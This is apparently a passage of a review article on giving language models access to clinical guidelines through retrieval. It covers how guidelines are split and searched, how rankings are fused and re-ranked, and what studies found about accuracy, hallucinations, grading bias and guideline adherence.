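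Cutting at headings put the right page in the top five results about as often as the four-part scheme did (87.4% against 87.9%), and both beat fixed blocks of 500 characters (80.4%). With a fixed budget of 4,000 characters of text, heading-based passages did best, at 93.0%. So cutting at headings gives most of the benefit for prose, and the extra work of the four-part scheme is worthwhile mainly for tables. Neither method handles every question. For example, the answer to how drug treatment differs between two types of lung cancer lay in two branches of a flowchart, and no single passage covered both. Lin and Du tested only the search, so their results don't show how much better the final answers would be.

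### Two rankings and a second look

The models that convert passages into numbers for indexing accept a limited length, and some systems drop whatever exceeds it. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) measured the effect on searches for questions that guidelines don't cover. The right document was in the top five results 57.9% of the time when the software kept only the first 512 tokens of each document, and 81.5% of the time when it split the documents into passages.

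Vollmer and colleagues searched by meaning and by keyword because the two methods fail on different questions. A search by meaning can match "blood thinner" to "anticoagulant", though it may blur two drugs with similar names. The keyword search, which uses a standard formula called BM25, gives extra weight to rare words, so it is good at exact drug names and poor at paraphrase. The two kinds of score are on different scales, and adding them would make little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only each passage's position in the two rankings:

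score = 1/(60 + rank by meaning) + 1/(60 + rank by keyword)

A passage that ranks first by meaning and fifth by keyword scores 1/(60 + 1) + 1/(60 + 5), or 0.0318. One that ranks second in both scores 1/(60 + 2) + 1/(60 + 2), or 0.0323, and ranks higher overall. The constant 60 shrinks the difference between neighboring ranks, so a passage ranked high in both lists can beat one ranked first in only one. Without it, the first passage would win by 1.2 to 1.0. But a passage at the top of one list and absent from the other scores only 0.0164, less than a passage ranked 50th in both. If the doctor asks about a new drug and only the keyword search matches its name, fusion can push the right passage down.

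The evidence that fusion improves the top result is mixed. Lewis and colleagues tested 7,901 questions against 10,195 passages. Searching by meaning alone put the right passage first 71.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for keywords alone and 69.9% for a weighted version of the fusion formula. Fusion did make bad misses rarer, and the worst rank for any correct passage improved from 251 to 185. Lin and Du's structured passages also did slightly better when searched by meaning alone than with fusion. In Sultana and colleagues' tests with textbooks, adding keywords lowered exam accuracy by about one point and took more than three times as long.

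Fusion makes more sense as a way to collect candidates for the next step, re-ranking. The first search converts the question and the passages into numbers separately, which is fast enough for thousands of passages but allows only a rough comparison. A re-ranker, also called a cross-encoder, processes the question and one passage together and scores how well they fit. This is too slow for the whole corpus, so Vollmer and colleagues re-ranked only 20 passages and Lewis and colleagues 15. In the NICE system, re-ranking raised the share of questions with the right passage in first place from 69.9% to 81.0%, the largest gain from any single change to that system's search. However, a re-ranker cannot recover a passage that is missing from the candidates.

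With re-ranking, the NICE system returned the right passage in its top ten results for 99.1% of questions. These questions were easier than a doctor's would be, because a language model wrote each one from the passage the search then had to find. Lewis and colleagues traced most of the failures to questions that were too vague, and preparing the documents differently will not fix those failures.

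### Rewriting the question

Evidence-based medicine sharpens a vague question with PICO, which splits it into the patient or population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. For the woman with pneumonia and influenza in the earlier example, the patient is an adult in hospital with severe pneumonia and a positive influenza test, the intervention is corticosteroids, the comparison is no corticosteroids and the outcome is death. Guideline panels frame their questions in much the same way, so a question in this form should resemble the text it needs to match.

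*PICOs-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) automated the idea. The system sorts the question into one of 22 medical disciplines. A language model rewrites the question in professional terms, extracts the PICO elements and searches an index of guidelines and other medical texts using only those elements. The model then answers the rewritten question from the search results. In one example, someone asked about a four-year-old nephew with a stuffy nose. Searching with the original wording returned the case of a 69-year-old man with heart disease, while searching with the PICO elements returned advice on sinusitis.

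They tested the method on 500 questions from a Chinese health forum and had two language models judge the answers. Baichuan2-13B checked whether each answer covered the content of the reply the forum user had picked as best. GPT-4o-mini focused mainly on whether the answer was correct.

| Answering model | Baichuan2 judge: original question → PICO (%) | GPT-4o-mini judge: original question → PICO (%) |
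|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B | 78.6 → 84.8 | 30.4 → 39.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.6 → 74.6 | 19.0 → 56.4 |
| Llama3-7B | 42.8 → 78.0 | 18.6 → 6.2 |

Llama's score drops in the last column because it often replied in English, which that judge counted as wrong. The disagreement between the judges is a more serious problem, since they scored the same Baichuan answers at 84.8% and 39.2%. Each judge also graded its own answers in one row. The size of the improvement is therefore very uncertain, and the scores measure the search only indirectly.

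Rewriting the question or extracting its PICO elements alone gave worse results than leaving the question unchanged. With Baichuan2 answering, rewriting alone scored 70.4% with the first judge, and extraction alone scored 64.6%. Rewriting alone adds words that match irrelevant passages, and extraction alone finds too little information when a patient has written two vague sentences.

A doctor's question is usually more precise than a forum post, so the gain would probably be smaller. The risk is also different, because if the software extracted "severe pneumonia" and dropped the influenza test, the search would find the main recommendation but might miss the exception. It seems safer to search with the original question as well, as Sultana and colleagues did when they rewrote exam cases into at most 12 keywords. Their approach added about one point of accuracy, which could be due to chance.

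### Can the model just have the whole guideline?

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the model could take in the entire document, and many models can. GPT-4.1 accepts a million tokens, and the average NICE guideline has about 9,600 words. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, a study of two German guidelines on diseases of the brain's blood vessels, suggests that long inputs may make retrieval obsolete for a small number of documents. Prompt caching would make long inputs cheaper by letting a provider reuse a document it has already processed instead of processing it again for each question.

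Giving a model the whole guideline works fairly well. In *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, three models that received the guideline as a PDF each followed it in 86.7% to 95.0% of 60 test items, and all three did better than without it. Because the guideline isn't split into passages, no exception can be lost between them.

Giving the model the full guideline doesn't remove the need to prepare it. Kresevic and colleagues described their method as retrieval-augmented, but they gave the model the full text every time instead of cutting it into passages. The model answered 67% of questions correctly with the raw text and 90% with the same guideline cleaned and restructured. Newer models handle messy input better, but a flowchart that has lost its arrows is as unreadable in a long prompt as in a short passage.

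The best recent evidence favors giving the model condensed, structured excerpts instead of full guidelines. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) compared the two and found the excerpts consistently better, particularly for smaller models. A full guideline covers several patient groups, degrees of severity and stages of treatment, and the branches that don't apply can distract the model. With the right excerpt, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave advice that followed the guideline 96.2% of the time. Some of the remaining errors occurred because the answer also depended on another section, which the full guideline would have included.

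That comparison somewhat favors excerpts, since the model received the correct ones and a real search sometimes returns the wrong ones. If a hospital has one or two short guidelines and a strong model, I expect that using the whole document is reasonable, provided someone has checked the tables.

 The choice disappears with a larger collection. The 300 NICE guidelines together run to about 2.9 million words, more than GPT-4.1 can accept.

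*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a system built on Gemini that combines the two approaches. Its corpus has 627 guidelines totalling 10.5 million tokens, but the model could take in only 2 million at a time. The developers had a model write an abstract of each guideline in advance, covering the relevant patients, conditions, symptoms, tests and treatments. For each new case, the system writes up to five search queries, compares them with the titles and abstracts, and loads the best matches in full. The developers tested different limits on the loaded text and settled on 256,000 tokens, or about six guidelines on average.

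This design never separates a recommendation from its exception, but it can still load the wrong guidelines. *Scalable Evaluation* found that search was weakest when the patient's first symptoms could point to many conditions. If a patient arrives with unexplained confusion and fever, the pneumonia guideline may not be among the six loaded.

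## Does access to guidelines make answers more accurate and safer?

Finding the right passage is useful only if the model then gives a better answer. The cleanest test is to ask one model the same questions with and without the guideline, keeping everything else the same. Few studies do this. Some compare a strong model with retrieval to a weaker one without it, and others don't test a model without retrieval. Most also take their correct answers from the guideline being searched, which gives the model with retrieval an advantage.

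### The same model, with and without the guideline

Vollmer and colleagues published the most careful comparison in August 2026, using their search system for the German oral cancer guideline. Clinicians and a medical informatician wrote 50 questions, and two reviewers took the correct answers from the guideline. Five models from 2025 answered every question twice under the same instructions, once from memory and once with the five passages the search ranked highest.

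An automated judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the correct one. It had no information about which model wrote the answer or whether that model had used the guideline. It scored accuracy from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully in line with the guideline). It separately flagged hallucinations, defined as invented specific details or claims that contradict the correct answer or established medical knowledge.

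| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with the guideline | Gain (95% confidence interval) | Answers with a hallucination, memory → guideline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36 → 4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64 → 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58 → 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26 → 2 |
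| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28 → 4 |

Across the five models, accuracy rose by 0.64 points (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). The number of answers with a hallucination fell from 106 of 250 (42%) to 10 (4%), and it fell steeply for every model.

Accuracy improved greatly for the three weaker models. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant, though DeepSeek's narrowly missed. Both already scored above 4 without the guideline, so they had less room to improve. The researchers then tested 25 more questions based on the guideline's recommendations, and all five models gained significantly, DeepSeek by 1.24 points and GPT-5 by 0.64. DeepSeek's score without the guideline was also lower on these questions (3.68, compared with 4.08). How much a strong model gains therefore depends on the questions, probably because these models know more about the usual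 treatment of oral cancer than about one German panel's recommendations.

Of the original 50 questions, 17 asked about specific recommendations and their grades, and the models were instructed to give grades where possible. A model without the document has to rely on its training data for whether the panel wrote "shall" or "should", or acknowledge that it lacks this information. This may explain part of the 42%. The judge's flag can cover both a wrong grade and a wrong operation, so the count doesn't show how many errors could have hurt a patient.

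Shorter answers also explain some of the gain. Answers written with the guideline averaged 264 words, compared with 484 for those written from memory, and a longer answer contains more claims that can be wrong. After the researchers adjusted for length, the accuracy gain shrank to 0.48 points, but the drop in hallucinations remained large.

A pilot with 20 questions on another German guideline, about jaw damage from drugs that slow bone loss, gave similar results. Accuracy rose by 1.07 points and hallucinations fell from 40% to 4%. Both guidelines belong to the same surgical specialty, so the pilot doesn't show that other fields would benefit as much.

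Better retrieval might remove much of the remaining error. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section of the oral cancer guideline, its accuracy was almost perfect and none of its 50 answers contained a hallucination. They tried this with only one model.

### The graders could tell which answers used the guideline

Three oral surgeons also graded the answers and were supposed to do so without knowing which systems had the guideline. In the first round, in late 2025, citations made this difficult. The assistant with the guideline, a version of GPT-5 with the PDF attached, cited the guideline in 89.3% of its answers, and no other system did so in more than 25.3%. For the second round, the researchers deleted every citation and mention of a source, then asked the surgeons to guess, for each answer, whether the model had used the guideline. The surgeons guessed correctly 98.5% of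 the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A grader who expects guideline-based answers to be better may score them higher. The surgeons gave the assistant with the guideline an average of 3.80 in the first round and 4.78 in the second. Vollmer and colleagues think expectation contributed to the rise, so they compare scores only within a round. The surgeons agreed closely with one another, but that doesn't rule out bias, because graders with the same expectation will tend to make the same mistake.

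A study like this may be impossible to blind. The researchers suspect that experts recognize the answers because they are more complete and closer to the source, and editing could not hide that without making the answers worse.

The automated judge doesn't fully solve the problem of the surgeons' failed blinding. It measured an average gain of 0.64 points, close to the surgeons' 0.61, but it graded the same text and could have responded to the same cues. The researchers also validated it against those surgeons. Automated judges tend to favor long, confident and heavily structured answers, but here the longer answers came from the models without the guideline, so a preference for length would have made the gain look smaller.

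The choice of judge can also change the result. In *Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care*, Pérez, Giraldo-Forero and colleagues (2025) gave seven models passages from Colombia's pregnancy guidelines. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, then graded how faithful all the answers were to those passages. GPT-4o ranked Claude 3.5 first, while Claude 3.5 ranked Mistral first. A physician who checked the answers for accuracy gave GPT-3.5 the highest score. The test had only ten questions and no version without retrieval, so it can't establish which model is best, but it does show that a single judge's ranking can be unreliable.

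Vollmer and colleagues give the most weight to figures taken directly from the search logs. The share of citations that matched the retrieved text rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. Graders' expectations can't affect this figure, but it measures only whether a doctor can trace an answer to its source. The starting figure had to be 0% because a model working from memory has no retrieved text to cite.

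They rank the hallucination flag next, because it is a yes-or-no comparison with a fixed answer. But the flagged rate changed so much between rounds that it is a poor guide to how often a doctor would meet a hallucination. In the first round, the surgeons flagged hallucinations in 1.3% to 10.0% of answers from the four models without the guideline, and in 7.3% of answers from the assistant with it. The researchers consider these early figures superseded, and in the second round the surgeons and the judge flagged similar shares of all answers (16.5% and 18.2%).

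### Guidelines against research articles

The first round included one direct test of whether the source needs to be a guideline. ConsensusGPT, an assistant that searches the scientific literature and also ran on GPT-5, scored 3.50 for accuracy. The assistant with the guideline scored 3.80, but the difference was not statistically significant. The four models without search scored between 2.54 and 2.86.

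This is weaker evidence for literature search than it seems. The round didn't include plain GPT-5, which was the strongest of the models working from memory when the researchers added it later, so some of ConsensusGPT's lead over the others probably came from its underlying model. The surgeons could also probably recognize the assistant with the guideline. With 50 questions, the test could have missed a real gap of 0.3 points.

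The literature may still have been enough for many of the questions, since the panel itself worked from published studies. The difference was clearer in the citations, where ConsensusGPT cited the German guideline, or one of its recommendations or evidence levels, in 22.7% of its answers. A doctor who needed to know what the guideline recommends, and how strongly, would often have had to look it up separately.

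### Wrong answers that remain

Studies in other specialties also found that retrieval reduced wrong answers but never eliminated them. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, wrote 130 questions from 13 American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Half asked for facts and half described invented patients. They asked seven models each question four times, most recently in November 2024, and then gave the best model, GPT-4o, access to the guidelines. Neurologists graded the answers without being told which model had written them.

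Without the guidelines, 60% of GPT-4o's answers were correct and 12% were wrong, while the rest had smaller inaccuracies. With the guidelines, 87% were correct and 4% were wrong. Its answers also became more consistent, with grades varying between repetitions for 15 of the 130 questions, compared with 33 before.

The 4% amounts to 19 of 520 answers. "Wrong" covered answers that were incorrect, highly incomplete, potentially dangerous or missed the question, so not all 19 were dangerous. Masanneck and colleagues describe errors in which systems with retrieval combined contradictory guidelines, repeated an outdated dose from a retrieved document, or found the right guideline but left out that a recommended treatment was off-label. In one case the model didn't answer the question and replied that no further input was needed because the retrieved guideline "looks good".

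*Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* reports a larger improvement from a much lower baseline. The researchers asked 85 questions about two German guidelines, on stroke and on narrowed neck arteries. With retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's correct answers rose from 20.0% to 57.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. Three other models answered only with retrieval, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was correct on 70.6% of questions and wrong on 10.6%.

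One researcher then looked for the cause of each of the 50 wrong answers that the four models gave with retrieval. In 40 cases the search failed, for example by confusing surgery on the artery with placing a stent, or by returning a table that software had made unreadable. In eight cases the model had the right text but misused it, for instance by misreading an age limit for an operation that relieves pressure on the brain after a stroke. The other two questions were too vague.

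Retrieving more text doesn't reliably improve answers. When *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* let a model load more than three guidelines per case, the model found more of the ones it needed, but the extra competing guidelines largely canceled out the benefit.

Questions about patients are harder than questions about facts. In the neurology study, GPT-4o with the guidelines correctly answered 92% of factual questions and 82% of patient cases. Masanneck and colleagues think the search is less precise for cases because cases are worded less like the guidelines. Only 11 of Vollmer and colleagues' 50 questions described a patient or required a clinical decision, so their averages mostly reflect easier questions than those a doctor would need help with.

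### Safe answers have to be complete

Lewis and colleagues tested their retrieval system for the British NICE guidelines on 70 questions. It raised the faithfulness score of OpenAI's O4-Mini from 34.8% to 99.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 58.9% from memory, 88.3% when it could search NICE's website and 99.1% with the retrieval system. A correct statement that a model remembers from somewhere else can lower its faithfulness score, so the low scores without retrieval don't mean that most of those answers were wrong.

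Seven National Health Service clinicians also graded the answers, but only those written with retrieval. They rated GPT-4.1 98.7% accurate and judged an average of one answer in 70 unsafe. O4-Mini's figures were 96.6% and three in 70. Lewis and colleagues call this a 67% reduction in unsafe answers, but it compares two models that both had the guidelines. Their study did not measure how safe either model's answers were without them.

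The clinicians' results show that a model can score high on faithfulness and still give unsafe answers. O4-Mini had the highest faithfulness score of any model but gave three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4.1. Most of the unsafe answers left out something important, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. A faithfulness check doesn't detect these omissions, as with the influenza exception in the pneumonia example.

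Retrieval may even encourage omissions, since it tends to make answers shorter. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) compares a system that searches eye-care guidelines with three recent OpenAI models on difficult questions. The system scored higher than GPT-5.4 for accuracy (0.66 against 0.53) but lower for completeness (0.05 against 0.11), and both completeness scores are very low. Its overall score was only slightly higher (0.386 against 0.376). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because it tests a whole system against other models rather than one model with and without retrieval.

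### When the answer key is the guideline

Vollmer and colleagues, Lewis and colleagues and both groups studying neurological guidelines took their correct answers or grading standards from the guidelines that their systems searched. Their scores therefore measure agreement with those guidelines, which favors a model that has the text over one that relies on its training. Vollmer and colleagues say that a better score is unsurprising in these conditions, and present the comparison between weak and strong models as more informative.

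Good advice can also disagree with the answer key. The German oral cancer guideline dates from March 2021, and the researchers collected answers in 2025 and 2026. If a model had recommended a better treatment introduced after the guideline, the judge could have marked the answer down or flagged it as a hallucination. Expert bodies also disagree with each other, as the two American societies do over antibiotics for some pneumonia patients with a virus. If one society's guideline were the key, a model that gave the other's advice would lose points.

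Agreement with a guideline is the right thing to measure for a hospital that has adopted the guideline and wants answers that follow it. But we can't tell from the size of the gain in agreement how much the medical advice improved.

One way to reduce the problem is to use questions from another source. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions that American cardiologists practice on before their board exam. They tested the models with and without a search of 123 guideline and textbook documents. The questions are presumably based on many of the same guidelines, so the answer key isn't completely independent, but nobody wrote them from the passages in the system's index.

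| Model | From memory (% correct) | With retrieval (% correct) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 57.5 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0 | 72.6 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7 | 78.0 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6 | 86.0 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 84.9 | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9 | 88.1 | No |

All 14 models improved with retrieval, nine of them significantly. The weakest gained most, although part of Llama's gain has little to do with cardiology, because without retrieval it tended to pick answer A whatever the question, and retrieval corrected this. DeepSeek R1, the strongest, gained about one point. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may gain no more than DeepSeek did. In Kim and colleagues' tests, where the system searched mostly research abstracts and Wikipedia, retrieval lowered the scores of most models.

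Access to guidelines raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers by 27 percentage points in the neurology test, where the answer key came from the guideline, and by 4 points in the cardiology test, where it came from a separate exam. The tests also differ in other ways. Without the guidelines, GPT-4o already scored higher in cardiology than in neurology, and multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck. Even so, the contrast fits the idea that an answer key taken from the guideline makes retrieval look more useful than it is for medical questions in general.

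Earlier research also points to a modest effect. A 2025 meta-analysis that Vollmer and colleagues cite pooled comparisons of biomedical systems with and without retrieval and found an odds ratio of 1.35 (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). At that ratio, a model that is right 60% of the time without retrieval would be right about 67% of the time with it. GPT-4o's improvement corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3 in the cardiology test and more than 4 in the neurology test. The meta-analysis combined different tasks, sources and older models, so it is mainly useful as a record of earlier findings.

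The most reliable finding is that models given the guideline contradict it or invent details much less often. In Vollmer and colleagues' study, this held for all five models, including the strong ones whose accuracy scores hardly changed. It also held on the second guideline and on the 25 extra questions, where hallucinations fell from 32% to 1%. In the neurology and stroke studies, human graders found that the share of wrong answers fell by more than half. The size of the drop is uncertain, and part of it reflects the answer key, but its direction doesn't depend on small differences on a 5-point scale, which a grader's expectations can most easily influence.

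### Doctors, caregivers and working clinics

Comparing a retrieval system with doctors seems closer to practice but has its own problems. Tung, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models*, built a tool that advises whether to give a man a PSA test, a blood test used to look for prostate cancer. It first estimates his life expectancy with a rule-based calculator and, if that is long enough, searches a European and an American guideline. They tested the tool and five junior doctors in Singapore on 44 invented cases.

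The tool followed a guideline in 95.5% of its answers. The doctors did so in 62.3% of their answers when working from memory and in 74.1% when they could look things up. Their errors included both ordering unnecessary tests and missing ones that the guidelines recommend.

The comparison favored the tool because an answer counted as correct if it agreed with either guideline. Where the two differed, the tool gave both recommendations, while the doctors generally followed one. The open-book condition was also hardly a fair test of what doctors can do with a guideline, since they took 28 seconds per case, only five seconds more than from memory, and the European document is 239 pages long. A doctor who had spent ten minutes with it might have done much better, but a busy clinic rarely allows that, which is why Tung and colleagues built the tool.

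The 95.5% comes from 220 answers, which are five runs of the same 44 cases. Every run gave the same recommendations, so in effect the tool got 42 cases right and two wrong. In one of the two, the life-expectancy calculator ruled out testing for a 72-year-old man with strong risk factors. In the other, the tool treated a PSA level of 2.8 as moderately raised and advised a repeat test, although the retrieved European passage gave 3.0 as the usual threshold. The researchers didn't test the model without the guidelines, so the study can't show how much of the tool's success came from retrieval and how much from the calculator or the model's own knowledge.

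*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the other studies. This review of dementia care concludes that retrieval made answers more usable but not more accurate, yet only one of its 11 studies used retrieval. In that study, 20 caregivers rated a chatbot built on GPT-4 and a specialist knowledge base at 83.8 on a usability questionnaire, compared with 72.5 for ordinary ChatGPT-3.5. The two chatbots ran on different models, and a usability questionnaire doesn't measure medical accuracy, so the study is weak evidence that retrieval fails to improve accuracy. The review's more important finding is that only two of the 11 studies counted hallucinations.

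Other fields have similar gaps. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) covers 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care from January 2024 to May 2026. Only 45 formally assessed safety. Of the 94 that used human graders, 26 reported how well the graders agreed. Of the 41 that used automated judges, 15 reported a safeguard against the judge's biases.

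Only 47 of the 157 studies measured the search separately from the final answer. Zhao and colleagues warn that without this separation, researchers can easily credit retrieval with an improvement that came from a better prompt, a different answer format or a quirk of the grading. Vollmer and colleagues avoided much of this risk by keeping the instructions fixed, logging what the search found and testing one model with the correct section.

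Most of the evidence also comes from outside the clinic. In 140 of the 157 studies, researchers tested the system only on prepared questions or cases. Two were prospective clinical studies, and three followed a system in actual use. Offline tests leave out incomplete records, time pressure and local habits. They also leave out the doctor, who may catch a wrong answer or ignore a correct one.

Lewis and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a private healthcare provider in Kenya. It followed more than 39,000 patient visits and randomized whether clinicians had an AI assistant that drew on summaries of relevant guidelines. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors. Unlike the question-and-answer studies, this one measured what clinicians did. But it only compared having the assistant with not having it, so it can't separate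 the effect of the guideline summaries from that of the model.

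## Does a model apply a guideline correctly once it has it?

To apply a recommendation, a model has to check the patient's details against every condition, notice any exceptions and give the resulting advice. In the neurology study, GPT-4o with the guidelines did worse on patient cases than on factual questions, but the search may have caused part of that gap. Other researchers have removed the search, either by testing the model from memory or by giving it the right text.

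### Recognizing a recommendation and acting on it

Tan and colleagues' test, CPGBench, measures these two abilities separately. For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a clinician gives a patient that advice. In the recognition test, the model being tested received the whole conversation and had to identify the advice and its source. In the adherence test, the conversation stopped just before the clinician gave the advice, and the model wrote the next reply. GPT-4o then judged whether the reply contained the recommendation. The models had no guideline text in either test.

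| Model | Recognized the recommendation (%) | Named the guideline (%) | Followed the recommendation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 29.7 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 13.2 | 50.0 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1 | 4.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8 | 8.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 7.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 4.2 | 37.3 |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3 | 3.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4 | 5.3 | 21.8 |

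The recognition test is closer to reading comprehension than to a test of medical knowledge, because the advice is already in the conversation. Tan and colleagues are therefore probably too generous to the models when they describe the difference between the first and last columns as a gap between knowing and doing. Llama 3 8B recognized as many recommendations as GPT-5 but followed only about a third as many, most likely because it knew less medicine.

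All eight models did slightly worse on the 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could kill or severely harm someone within hours or days. GPT-5 followed 61.3% of these, and Llama 3 8B followed 16.7%.

Newer models recall guidelines almost perfectly but do much worse when applying them to patient cases. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems in Chinese, including GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenEvidence. Every system correctly answered at least 97% of 319 multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations. The systems earned between 29% and 66% of the available points on 852 short cases that stated the question and supplied all the facts needed, and between 18% and 45% on 365 real laboratory reports with no question stated.

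Part of that drop is due to the marking. The multiple-choice questions named the guideline and listed the right answer among the options, while the cases needed a written answer. For the laboratory reports, the systems averaged only 16.5% on matching the patient to the evidence, but those points required the answer to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, and the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. They averaged 36.6% on applying the rule to the patient, which is a fairer measure and still low.

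*NPCBench* (2026), which covers cancer of the upper throat behind the nose, adds a test of applying a single rule, a step between recalling a rule and managing a patient. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.0% on recall, 92.5% on applying a single rule and 71.9% on planning care for a whole case. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly identical scores on the two simpler tasks but scored 63.5% and 51.8% on planning, so a model's knowledge of the guideline poorly predicts how well it will combine several rules for one patient. The recall scores also depended partly on the question format, since accuracy fell by 7.0 points for Gemini and 15.5 for GPT-5.1 when the researchers removed the answer options from 71 of the questions.

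### What counts as not following the guideline

CPGBench scores a reply 1 if it contains the target recommendation and 0 if it doesn't. A model therefore gets 0 if it recommends a different but equally acceptable drug, or if it asks the patient a sensible question before giving any advice. Weak recommendations count as much as strong ones.

Tan and colleagues' own check suggests that many replies were partly correct. The clinicians and medical students who reviewed a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts could give half marks, and they did so for about 44% of the replies. GPT-4o had scored a little over half of these as failures and the rest as successes. It could also be lenient, as when a guideline recommended tebentafusp, an immunotherapy for a cancer of the eye, and GPT-4o accepted a reply that mentioned only that newer treatments "like immunotherapy" might be an option. The human reviewers and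 GPT-4o agreed well on the clear cases, so the ranking of the models is probably sound. The 63.2% figure is much less reliable, because a different rule for partial answers could raise or lower it substantially.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* uses a more lenient scale. Its top grade covers both the recommended action and a clinically appropriate alternative, such as an equivalent drug from the same class. The three lower grades depend on how much harm departing from the recommendation could do. The cases come from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that condenses guidelines for clinicians. Answering from memory, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite earned the top grade in 71.6% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 83.1%. Fewer than 1% of answers got the bottom grade, which is for a contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign.

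These scores are higher than GPT-5's in CPGBench, but the models are newer, the cases are different and the scale accepts alternatives. Nobody has run the same models on both tests, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes to the higher scores.

The same study also had nine primary care physicians write plans for 200 of the cases, with their usual references but no AI. They earned the top grade 50.5% of the time and the bottom grade 2.0% of the time. They lost most of their marks by leaving things out, and more than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care outside their normal work. Doctors also write shorter plans than models do. A low adherence score can therefore reflect a brief plan or a case outside the doctor's normal work, as well as bad advice.

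### With the right decision tree in the prompt

The cleanest way to test whether a model applies a guideline correctly is to give it exactly the guideline it needs. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 55 decision trees from NCCN guidelines on 17 cancers. Each path through a tree, from the first question to the final recommendation, describes a type of patient. Language models wrote invented cases from these paths, and the answer options for each case were all the final recommendations in its tree. Filtering left 7,747 multiple-choice questions.

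Without the trees, the best of the 25 models, GPT-4.1, answered 64.4% correctly. Li and colleagues then put the correct tree into the prompt as structured text for 17 of the models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Without the tree (% correct) | With the tree (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4 | 77.5 |
| o4-mini | 60.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.5 | 76.9 |
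| Qwen3-14B | 55.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6 | 67.1 |
| Meditron-70B | 25.3 | 49.0 |

Most models improved a great deal, but even the best still got more than one question in five wrong when given the right tree. A small model that Li and colleagues trained to pick the tree chose the correct one 98% of the time, so that step would not have been the obstacle.

Some of the remaining errors may be due to the questions. In the published example, a 32-year-old man has acute promyelocytic leukemia, a blood cancer. He went into remission on two drugs, all-trans retinoic acid and arsenic trioxide, and relapsed five months after finishing them. In the path Li and colleagues trace through the tree, a relapse within six months counts as early, and his history leads to a regimen based on arsenic trioxide. If that brings a second remission and he can't have a transplant, the tree recommends six cycles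 of arsenic trioxide as consolidation, which is further treatment to keep the cancer from returning.

A model should therefore have to work out how soon he relapsed, which drugs he had taken, whether he is in remission again and whether a transplant is possible. But the case description includes the plan to "initiate arsenic trioxide for a total of six cycles". It ends by asking for the next step in consolidation, and option B is "Arsenic trioxide consolidation", so a reader who knew no medicine could answer correctly. The description also contradicts the path, since the man receives an anthracycline-based regimen after his relapse instead of the one based on arsenic trioxide.

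The second published example also hints at the answer. A 16-year-old has Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, and treatment has cleared the tumors that had spread to his lungs. The question ends by asking whether to consider irradiating the whole lung, which is the correct option. GPT-4.1 still chose more chemotherapy with palliative surgery when it didn't have the tree. With the tree, it reached the correct answer and explained each branch it took.

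Clues like these make the scores too high, and contradictions make them too low. Neither problem is surprising given how the questions were made. Fourteen language models wrote the cases, one of them with only a billion parameters. A third-year medical student and five people from biology, bioengineering and population health rated a sample of 500 for clinical quality, and a small model trained on their ratings graded the other 15,500. A question could be kept with a middling score for fit with its path, which the rating guide defines as "multiple inaccuracies but generally reasonable".

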